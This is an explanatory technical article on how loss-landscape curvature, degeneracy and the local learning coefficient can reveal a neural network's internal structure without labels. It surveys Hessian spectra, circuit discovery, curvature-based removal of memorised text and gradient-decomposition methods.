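# Loss landscape geometry as a label-free signal of a neural network's internal structure

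## What is the geometry of a loss landscape, and when is a signal from it label-free?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. For a fixed text, the loss is a function $L(w)$ of the weights $w$, called the loss landscape, on a space with one dimension for each weight. A trained network is one point in that space, and the geometry of the landscape near that point is how the loss changes as the weights move slightly in different directions.

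Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, suspect that this local geometry carries information about the algorithm a network has learned.

### Slope, curvature and the Fisher matrix

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the loss. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and training repeatedly takes a small step the other way. At a minimum $w^*$ the gradient is zero, so the leading change in the loss comes from the second derivatives, which form a matrix $H$ called the Hessian:

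$$L(w^*+\delta) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. A step of length $r$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ raises the loss by about $\mu r^2/2$. The loss therefore rises steeply along directions with large eigenvalues and, to this order, does not rise along directions with eigenvalue zero.

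Training usually stops before the network reaches a minimum, so the gradient is not quite zero. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out a second problem. Two different functions can have the same average loss on a dataset, so changing the weights without changing the loss may still change what the network does. Both problems go away if change is measured from the model's own predictions instead of from the correct answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. Averaged over inputs, the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's is never negative, and it is zero at the trained weights, so they are an exact minimum. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability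 at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses it for this reason.

The Hessian of this divergence is the Fisher information matrix, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) explains. According to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), the Fisher matrix and the ordinary Hessian average the same second derivatives, but the Fisher matrix uses outputs drawn from the model, while the Hessian uses outputs from the data. The choice between them therefore matters less as the model's predictions match the data better.

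### Degeneracy

Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its output depends only on their sum. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $K(u,v)=(u+v)^2$. Adding 0.3 to $u$ and subtracting 0.3 from $v$ leaves the loss unchanged. All four entries of the Hessian equal 2, and its eigenvalues are 4, for the direction in which both weights increase equally, and 0, for the direction in which their changes cancel. The loss is minimized along the whole line $u+v=0$. The settings with loss below a small tolerance $\epsilon$ form a strip around that line, and the strip's area within any bounded region shrinks like $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The loss $u^2+v^2$ is minimized only at a single point, so the settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc, whose area shrinks like $\epsilon$. The local learning coefficient is the exponent of $\epsilon$, which is ½ for the first loss and 1 for the second.

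Such freedom is called degeneracy, and real networks have a great deal of it. Some of it comes from the architecture. In the part of a language model called an attention head, two weight matrices affect the output only through their product, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, so one can double the first and halve the second without changing the output. This holds for every network of the same design, so it doesn't show what any particular one has learned. Other degeneracy depends on the solution that training found. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the example of a dead neuron. A common type of neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative on all the data, the weights that carry its output onward multiply zero, and they can take any value. This degeneracy does reflect the learned algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm doesn't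 use the neuron.

The loss can rise even along a direction of zero curvature, so such a direction is not necessarily free. For example, the loss $w^4$ has a Hessian of zero at its minimum but still rises on either side, though more slowly than a parabola near the minimum. The term degeneracy covers this case too. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss $c^2w^2+w^4$ with $c$ very small. The quadratic term dominates when $|w|<|c|$, and the quartic term dominates when $|w|>|c|$, so how free a direction looks can depend on how far one moves along it. The set of minima may also cross itself. The loss $u^2v^2$ is zero on both axes, and its Hessian is zero where they cross, even though the loss rises in most directions away from that point.

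### Transformers, circuits and the induction circuit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each token position, and each layer adds to these vectors. The running total is called the residual stream. A layer contains several attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give that position and every earlier one, then adds a mixture of their contents using those weights. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Because the outputs of the heads and MLPs add up, researchers can ask what a single head or MLP contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this property as central to the study of these models. Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, has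 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The basic test of whether a component belongs to a circuit is to ablate it, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average, and see how the predictions change. But attention heads and neurons often take part in several unrelated computations, so researchers also look for finer units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable subject or pattern in the text.

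The best-known circuit in language models is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should predict "ley". Two heads in different layers do this together:

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds to the vector there the information that the preceding token was "Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position whose vector carries that information, and copies the token it finds there, "ley", into the prediction.

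*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer would not be enough because, before the first step, the vectors at "ley" and the second "Durs" have nothing in common.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. In a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the real attention patterns in a two-layer model with idealised ones. Exact attention to the previous token prevented 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule prevented about 65%, and a rule that also matched two-token sequences prevented a further 10%, so the textbook description of that head is incomplete. The circuit also matters in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*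 (2025) reports that zeroing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

Several studies of loss geometry use a small two-layer transformer whose induction circuit is already known. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) labels each attention head by its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero. In this notation, the transformer's previous-token heads are 0:1 and 0:4, and its induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7.

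### Reconstruction by hypothesis

People have mostly found circuits of this kind by guessing and testing. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the usual workflow with a study of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model gives higher probability to numbers above 17. The researchers wrote a set of such prompts and scored the model by the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. They also wrote a second set of prompts that gives no reason to prefer any ending. They found which components mattered by swapping internal values from runs on the second set into runs on the first. Then they worked out what each group of components did. Some respond to the "17", and later ones raise the probability of larger numbers.

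Software can now do part of this. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those whose removal harms the prediction. On the same task it kept 68 of 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But a person still has to supply the behaviour and the prompts, and the algorithm does not explain what the remaining parts do. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, to explain them, researchers rely on intuition to form a hypothesis and then design custom experiments to test it, often repeating the process several times. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes manual circuit discovery as labour-intensive, dependent on subjective choices about what to test, and unable to scale to the thousands of connections in even a moderately sized model.

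Language models can increasingly do the work, so labour may be a less serious problem than the need for someone to think of the hypothesis in the first place. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A person would probably add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A search for carrying would have found nothing, and that failure would not have pointed towards the Fourier method.

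A measurement that needs no hypothesis is attractive because it can be automated. Ji and colleagues observe that people put circuit accounts together by hand, for one task and one moment of training at a time, whereas a computer can repeat a geometric measurement for every component at every saved stage of training. They measured the curvature of all 144 components of Pythia-1B at 154 stages, for a total of 22,176 measurements. They also acknowledge that the geometry alone does not identify the computation behind a change.

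The intuition is that changing a weight raises the loss if a computation on the data depends on that weight, and otherwise has no effect. If a model predicts repeated names with an induction circuit, for example, disturbing the weights that make a head attend one position back will spoil those predictions and raise the loss. The pattern of directions in which the weights can and can't move freely would then reflect the algorithm, and one might hope to infer the algorithm from it. Hoogland calls the hypothesis that the geometry reflects the algorithm "structural Bayesianism", and *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) applies it to simple abstract computers. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) rests on the same hypothesis and uses susceptibilities, which measure how a network responds to a slight change in its data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a related idea to split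 a network's weights into pieces, such that the pieces unused on a given input can be removed without harming the output.

### Four places where human choices enter

A signal is label-free if nobody has to specify beforehand which algorithm, feature or circuit to look for. People may still choose how to divide the network into parts, which data to use, what to call the structures they find, and how to check that the result is right.

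Researchers can compute a Hessian over all the weights at once, but many studies measure one attention head at a time, which assumes that heads are sensible units. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that networks divide naturally this way. The division affects the result even in the two-weight example, where the loss is $(u+v)^2$. With either weight fixed, the loss is an ordinary parabola in the other, so both weights look fully constrained when measured separately. Only a joint measurement reveals the free direction, along which $u+v$ stays constant.

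The geometry of a loss landscape depends on the data, because the loss is an average over some body of text. For example, a neuron that is dead on English prose may be active on computer code. A large sample of ordinary training text introduces fairly few assumptions about what the researcher hopes to find, but prompts written to elicit one behaviour introduce many, because they define the task in human terms before any measurement. Results on such prompts can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a circuit matched the model's average performance on a task but approximated the model poorly on individual examples.

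A geometric measurement yields numbers, and perhaps groups of heads or tokens with similar numbers. A person then looks at a group and gives it a name, such as "induction". Such names can be imprecise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in the model Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a previous-token head. Over 150 samples of text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Language models can do some of the naming. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on four models, since superseded, on a set of small circuits with known functions. The best agent chose the right category for 79% of components, but it was choosing from five categories that the researchers had defined. On free-form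 descriptions, no agent scored above 0.59 out of 1.

Anyone testing a hypothesis about a network's internal structure must decide what would count as confirmation, and the result can depend on details of the test. Conmy and colleagues tested their algorithm on two small transformers built to run known programs. It did poorly when they replaced internal values with values from other inputs, but recovered one of the circuits perfectly when they used zeros instead. The agents that Khan and colleagues studied failed more often at testing hypotheses than at forming them. Comparing results with a published circuit avoids some of these difficulties, but people had to find that circuit by hand first. Haklay and colleagues add that an agent built on a language model may remember the published answer, and they found signs of this in at least one of their six tasks. Curvature measurements don't have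 this problem, although the people who interpret them usually know which heads they expect to see.

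## What does curvature reveal about what a network has learned?

A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with a hundred trillion entries, too many to compute or store. Researchers can still estimate its spectrum, the full set of its eigenvalues, from how the Hessian acts on a modest number of vectors.

### Estimating the spectrum

For any vector $z$ in weight space, the product $Hz$ describes how the gradient begins to change as the weights move in the direction of $z$. A computer can obtain $Hz$ without forming $H$ by taking the inner product of the gradient with $z$, which is a single number, and differentiating that number with respect to the weights. *Neumann Optimizer* (2017) notes that this takes almost as little computation as the gradient.

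Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, used such products to estimate the spectra of image classifiers with more than ten million weights. Their method, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, has five steps:

1. Draw a random vector $z$.
2. Multiply by the Hessian again and again to get $Hz$, $H^2z$ and so on, each time subtracting whatever lies along the earlier vectors. This gives $m$ perpendicular directions.
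3. Write the Hessian's action on those directions alone as an $m\times m$ matrix $T$, which is small enough to diagonalise exactly.
4. Place a point of the estimated spectrum at each eigenvalue of $T$, with a weight equal to the square of the first entry of the matching eigenvector.
5. Repeat with fresh random vectors and average the results.

A random vector overlaps equally, on average, with every eigenvector of the Hessian, so averaging over many such vectors weights every eigenvalue equally. For each vector, the $m$ weighted points give the correct average for any polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$, so a few dozen directions can approximate the effect of millions.

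The two-weight loss $(u+v)^2$, whose Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0, illustrates the steps. Starting from $z=(1,0)$, the product $Hz$ is $(2,2)$, and subtracting the part along $z$ leaves the direction $(0,1)$. These two directions span the whole space, so $T$ equals $H$ and the method recovers the correct spectrum, with eigenvalues 4 and 0 each given weight ½. For real networks, Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 directions. They checked the method on a network of 15,910 weights, where exact calculation is possible. The estimated and exact curves each enclosed an area of 1, and the area between them was about 0.0012. The method is still slow on larger networks. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, a single random vector took about half as long as training the network.

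### A flat bulk and a few steep outliers

Ghorbani and colleagues found large negative eigenvalues at the start of training, which disappeared within the first 1% of training steps. After that, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero, forming the bulk of the spectrum. A few eigenvalues, called outliers, can lie far above the bulk.

Sagun and colleagues had already seen this pattern in 2016 and 2017, in small two-layer classifiers. They also noticed that a classifier had about as many outliers as classes. A network that sorts images into ten categories would have nine or ten steep directions, however many weights it had.

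The explanation starts with the chain rule. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The Hessian splits accordingly into two terms:

$$H=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_x J_x^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p_x)-p_xp_x^\top\right)J_x}_{G}\;+\;R$$

Here $J_x$ contains the gradient of each logit on input $x$, and $p_x$ contains the predicted probabilities. The remainder $R$ contains the second derivatives of the logits, multiplied by the model's errors. Those errors average to zero if the labels are sampled from the model's own predictions, so $G$ is the Fisher matrix. Experiments have traced the outliers to $G$ and most of the bulk to $R$.

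Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, points out that $G$ is a second-moment matrix, not a covariance. It averages products of gradient vectors without first subtracting their mean, so the means contribute to the curvature. Suppose the gradient vectors fall into $C$ equally large clusters, with perpendicular centres of length $a$ and a small scatter of variance $s^2$ in every direction. The second-moment matrix then has eigenvalue $a^2/C+s^2$ along each centre and $s^2$ in every direction perpendicular to all the centres, which gives $C$ outliers above a flat bulk.

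Papyan found this arrangement in real classifiers. Each combination of an example and a logit has one gradient vector, weighted by the predicted probability. Averaging these vectors over the examples of one class, and over the logits of all the other classes, gives one centre per class. The centres lay far apart, with little scatter around each, and Papyan could predict the size of the largest outliers from the averages alone. In networks trained on the image collection ImageNet, the vectors first clustered by logit and regrouped by true class only after about 10 passes through the data in one architecture and 18 in another. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) gives a finer count: one isolated eigenvalue, then $C-1$ large ones, then about $C^2$ smaller ones that may blur together into a "mini-bulk".

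The outliers seem to reveal little about what the network has learned, because they mostly reflect the number of labels, which is already known from the task. In *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, Fort and Ganguli (2019) found that the gradients of one logit point in similar directions on all inputs, while the gradients of different logits are nearly perpendicular. They then replaced the real gradients with random vectors, using one random centre per logit plus random scatter. This model reproduces the outliers even though it has no architecture and no learned features. The clustering of the real gradients is also present before training begins.

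The outlier eigenvalues also depend on the network's design. Ghorbani and colleagues found that they were much weaker in networks with batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over a small batch of examples. The outliers returned when they removed the operation, and also when they kept it but computed the mean and variance over the whole dataset, so a detail of the training procedure can change the most visible feature of the spectrum.

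The more useful idea from this work is that gradients reveal groups in the data, which researchers have since applied to the tokens that a language model reads. Researchers have also computed spectra for language models, including the Fisher spectrum of Pythia-1B. But the clearest evidence that curvature separates different kinds of learned behaviour comes from the flat part of the spectrum.

### Memorised text lies in the flat directions

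Large language models can recite some passages of their training data word for word. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire (2025) used curvature to find the parts of the weights that this recitation depends on, then removed them. They worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights and public training data.

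Even one weight matrix of such a model has a Hessian too large to handle, so they used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Let $a$ be the vector of activations entering a matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $Wa$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is then $ga^\top$. K-FAC treats $g$ and $a$ as independent, so it can describe the curvature with two much smaller matrices, the average of $gg^\top$ and the average of $aa^\top$. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of the first with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of the second with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, the curvature of the loss along the weight direction $u_iv_j^\top$ is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$.

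One can write $W$ exactly as a sum of these directions:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$$

The edit ranks the directions by $\lambda_i\mu_j$, keeps the steepest ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature.

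Removing flat directions can erase memorised text because flatness is measured on average over many inputs. Earlier studies had found that the loss on an individual memorised example is unusually sharp, since a small disturbance stops the network from reciting it. But each memorised passage tends to have its own sharp directions, so they look flat on average, while directions that many inputs share stay steep. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 on one passage in a million and zero on the rest has an average curvature of 0.001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage has an average of 1.

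Measurements taken before the edit fit this account. In layer 22, memorised text produced activations 23.1% stronger than ordinary text did along the flattest half of the directions. Along the steepest tenth, ordinary text produced activations 26% stronger than memorised text did.

Merullo and colleagues then compared the edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised and ordinary text to learn which weights to remove. The other method, which doesn't use curvature, applies the singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into perpendicular components ordered by size, then drops the smallest. The percentages in the table are the share of passages that each model still recited exactly. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

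| Model and edit | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B, curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

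BalancedSubnet was trained on passages like those in the first column but not on the quotations, and it left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit generalised far better. However, SVD did about as well as the curvature edit on the 7B model, so these results alone don't show that curvature is necessary. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components of a trained matrix may tend to line up with the steep directions anyway. Curvature had a clearer advantage on the quotations in the smaller model.

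The curvature edit also had an advantage over SVD in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The classifier could only learn those labels by memorising them. The edit reduced the share of these images given their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. SVD removed just as much memorisation but recovered the true label for only 58.9% of the randomly labelled images.

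More surprisingly, the edit harmed some other abilities much more than others. The 7B model kept 95–106% of its original score on tests of logical reasoning, and 93–99% on questions that came with a text containing the answer. It kept 74–86% on factual questions without such a text, and only 66–74% on arithmetic-heavy mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model and set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy barely fell on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies.

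The model may have partly memorised arithmetic, or it may have a precise general method that uses directions few other inputs need. Either would produce low average curvature, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about which is right. Curvature shows how widely the data depend on a direction, but not whether that direction holds a stored answer or a step in a calculation.

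Ranking the directions requires no labels, because K-FAC needs only ordinary text and outputs sampled from the model. The researchers did use labels to choose the layers, testing different ones on passages they knew the model had memorised. Measuring the curvature of the loss with respect to a model's inputs, instead of its weights, also works better in aggregate than for individual training examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this input curvature can show when an image generator starts to memorise, but not how often it copies a particular training image.

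### Can degeneracy supply the parts?

After directions are sorted from steep to flat, a person still has to work out what the parts of the network are. Bushnaq and colleagues propose finding the parts using degeneracy, the existence of weight changes that don't affect the network's behaviour. A description that ignores those changes should be simpler and closer to the actual computation. The researchers identify three features of a network's internal structure that cause degeneracy.

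The simplest source of free directions is redundancy among activations. If two neurons always have the same value, moving some outgoing weight from the first to the second doesn't affect the next layer. More generally, each linear relation among a layer's activations that holds on all the data gives one free direction for every neuron in the next layer.

A similar redundancy can occur in a layer's outputs. If some combination of them has no effect on the network's final output, the weights that produce it can change without changing the loss, at least to second order. Larger changes may still raise the loss.

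The third source is synchronised neurons, which switch on for exactly the same inputs. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative input and is linear whenever it is on. Two synchronised ReLU neurons therefore act together as a linear block, and mixing their incoming weights leaves the network's output unchanged if the outgoing weights undo the mixing. Each such pair adds two free directions. If every neuron in a layer is synchronised, the matrices before and after the layer act as a single matrix, so the layer adds no computation of its own. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have the same kind of freedom.

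To remove the first two kinds of redundancy, Bushnaq and colleagues designed the interaction basis, a new set of coordinates for the activations of each layer. It relies on the same approximation as K-FAC, and they compute it in four steps:

1. Find the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and drop those with no variation.
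2. Rescale the remaining directions so that the activations vary equally along each.
3. Rotate to the directions that best separate strong from weak effects on the output, and drop those with no effect.
4. Scale each direction by the size of its effect.

The interaction basis is a list of directions that both vary with the data and matter to the output. It drops any direction that the rest of the network doesn't use, whereas principal component analysis (PCA), which covers only the first step of finding the basis, would rank such a direction highly if it varied greatly. The basis also stays the same, apart from sign flips, if someone rewrites a layer's activations in different linear coordinates and adjusts the weights to match.

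In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that measures each direction's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. They worked backwards through each network, then drew a graph whose nodes were the new directions and whose edges showed how strongly one influenced another. They used a community-detection algorithm to look for groups of nodes that might be circuits, without having to specify a task or a circuit.

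The first test used five small transformers that add numbers modulo 113. Such networks usually solve the problem with waves of a few frequencies, so ideally each frequency would have its own group of directions. In the middle layer, PCA kept about 14 irrelevant directions across the five networks, while the new basis kept only three. To preserve 99.9% accuracy, the new basis needed fewer connections than PCA across attention in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. Its directions were not reliably closer to single frequencies than PCA's. The groups separated the frequencies fairly well in one hand-picked network and less clearly in the others.

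The second test used a small network that sorts images into six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. With only 25 connections between each pair of layers, its accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In each layer, the method isolated a single direction that tracked the difference between animals and vehicles, which PCA had spread over several directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues set this direction to its average value for the correct category, the network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles. The method found the direction by itself, but a person recognised what it represented.

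The method worked much less well on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variation. Most of the others had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that did not predict which tokens gave it intermediate values. The researchers could remove 80–95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, but they could remove nearly as many using PCA. They found no sign of separate modules.

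Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the assumption of a basis was wrong. A basis of a 768-dimensional space, like GPT-2 Small's residual stream, has only 768 directions. Language models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. They do this by using overlapping directions and relying on few features being active at once. No set of perpendicular directions can separate such features, however well it accounts for degeneracy.

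### Decomposing gradients instead

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, a method that avoids this limit by learning overlapping directions in weight space. It is based on the idea that a given input uses only a small part of a network. For any one input, many of the directions that matter to the data as a whole should then have little effect. L3D looks for a set of directions, called subnetworks, of which only a few are needed to explain how the weights affect the output on each input.

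It works with first derivatives instead of curvature. For each input, it picks another input at random, measures how far apart the network's two outputs are, and computes the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights. The gradient shows which weight changes would move the first output towards or away from the second. L3D then learns two linear maps, $V^{\text{in}}$ and $V^{\text{out}}$. The first converts a gradient into one number per subnetwork, and the second rebuilds the gradient from the largest of these numbers, usually the top 10% in a batch. Training reduces the relative error

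$$\frac{\lVert \nabla D-V^{\text{out}}\Lambda V^{\text{in}}\nabla D\rVert}{\lVert \nabla D\rVert}$$

where $\nabla D$ is the gradient and $\Lambda$ keeps only those largest numbers. Each column of $V^{\text{out}}$ is a subnetwork, in the form of a direction in which one can move the weights. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but for gradients with respect to weights instead of activations.

Chrisman and colleagues tried L3D on four toy networks in which they knew what each part should do:

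- In a network that squeezes five features through two hidden neurons and reconstructs them, L3D found one subnetwork per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%.
- In a network that computes weighted sums of ten inputs, the computations share weights. L3D found one subnetwork per input, with an error of 6.4%. The coefficients read off from the subnetworks matched the true ones with an $r^2$ of 0.92.
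- In a network with 30 inputs that are active in groups of five, L3D had eight subnetworks available. It used one for each of the six groups and left the other two idle.
- In a network with four hidden layers that squares each of its five inputs, L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but the error was 32%. With only five subnetworks, the 10% rule allowed less than one per input on average, which probably explains much of the error.

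Moving the weights along one subnetwork mostly changed the output it belonged to, even in the squaring network. L3D uses only local gradients, so this result could easily have failed to hold over larger distances. The second network is the most encouraging case because L3D separated its circuits even though they overlap in weight space.

The evidence from real models is much more limited. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block of a language model into 100 subnetworks, with a 40% error. The model had eight million weights and was trained on children's stories. Some subnetworks were easy to interpret. For example, one was most active after "Once upon", and another after "Thank", where the next word is "you". In a small image model the error was lower, at 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks were idle and many of the rest were harder to interpret. The researchers describe these results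 as mainly qualitative. They chose the block, the number of subnetworks and their complexity somewhat arbitrarily, and a person still has to interpret each subnetwork from examples. Knowing which phrases activate a subnetwork also doesn't explain how the block computes its response to them.

Parameter decomposition methods, such as the one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have a similar aim but split up the weights instead of the gradients.

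### What second derivatives leave out

The eigenvectors of a Hessian are always perpendicular, but the weight directions that different computations use need not be. Suppose one computation depends on the weights along a unit vector $a$ and another along a unit vector $b$, both matter equally, and $a\cdot b=0.6$. The Hessian is then proportional to $aa^\top+bb^\top$. Its eigenvectors lie along $a+b$ and $a-b$, with eigenvalues in the ratio 1.6 to 0.4, so each one mixes the two computations. Even if $a$ and $b$ were perpendicular, they would have equal eigenvalues, so any perpendicular pair of directions in their plane would also be eigenvectors. We therefore can't recover the two computations from the spectrum alone. Merullo and colleagues largely avoid the problem by comparing broad bands of directions rather than assigning a function to any single direction.

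Curvature also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, multiplying the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. For example, if a neuron with incoming weight $w_1$ and outgoing weight $w_2$ should turn an input of 1 into an output of 1, its squared error is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ for positive weights. At $w_1=w_2=1$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4. At $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$, the function is identical, but the largest eigenvalue is about 200. The other eigenvalue is zero in both cases, so rescaling changes the curvature in the steep direction but not the number of flat directions. Training often penalises large weights, which discourages such extreme settings. Still, a difference in curvature between two networks, or between two stages of training,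 doesn't by itself show a difference in what they compute.

Even the number of flat directions can be misleading. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the local learning coefficient equals half the Hessian's rank (its number of nonzero eigenvalues) only when the loss is locally a sum of squares. In general, half the rank is a lower bound. For example, a constant loss, $w^4$ and $u^2v^2$ all have a Hessian of rank zero at the origin, but their learning coefficients are 0, ¼ and ½.

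It is also hard to tell which eigenvalues are zero in a large network. The spectra that Ghorbani and colleagues estimated blur each eigenvalue by about 0.003, so a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 looks the same as one with none. Such directions can matter in total, since in one network without batch normalisation the eigenvalues near zero made up almost half of the sum of all the eigenvalues' absolute values. Merullo and colleagues also warn that their smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unreliable. Nearly all of a network's directions lie in the flat bulk, where second derivatives are least informative about how far the weights can move before the loss rises.

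## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and can it be estimated?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures flatness using volume instead of derivatives, so it also captures the slow rises in loss that the Hessian misses.

### Counting nearly optimal weights

Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$. In simple cases this volume follows a power law as the tolerance shrinks:

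$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. Small examples can be worked out by hand:

| Loss | Number of weights | Settings with loss below $\epsilon$ | Volume shrinks like | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1 | interval from $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | ½ |
| $w^4$ | 1 | interval from $-\epsilon^{1/4}$ to $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | ¼ |
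| 0 (an unused weight) | 1 | every nearby setting | does not shrink | 0 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 2 | strip around the line $u+v=0$ | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | ½ |
| $u^2+v^2$ | 2 | disc of radius $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | $\epsilon$ | 1 |

A lower LLC means the weights have more freedom. If the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the interval for $w^2$ shrinks by a factor of 100, but the interval for $w^4$ shrinks by only 10. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also interprets the LLC in terms of information. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so specifying a point in the smaller region takes $\lambda$ more bits.

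Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, which have a single best setting, with the loss curving upwards in every direction around it. With $d$ weights, the nearly optimal settings form an ellipsoid. The length of each axis is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$ and the LLC is always $d/2$. The curvatures affect only the constant $c$, so the losses $w^2$ and $1000w^2$ both have an LLC of ½. In a degenerate model the LLC can be much lower than $d/2$, and it can differ between two minima of the same network.

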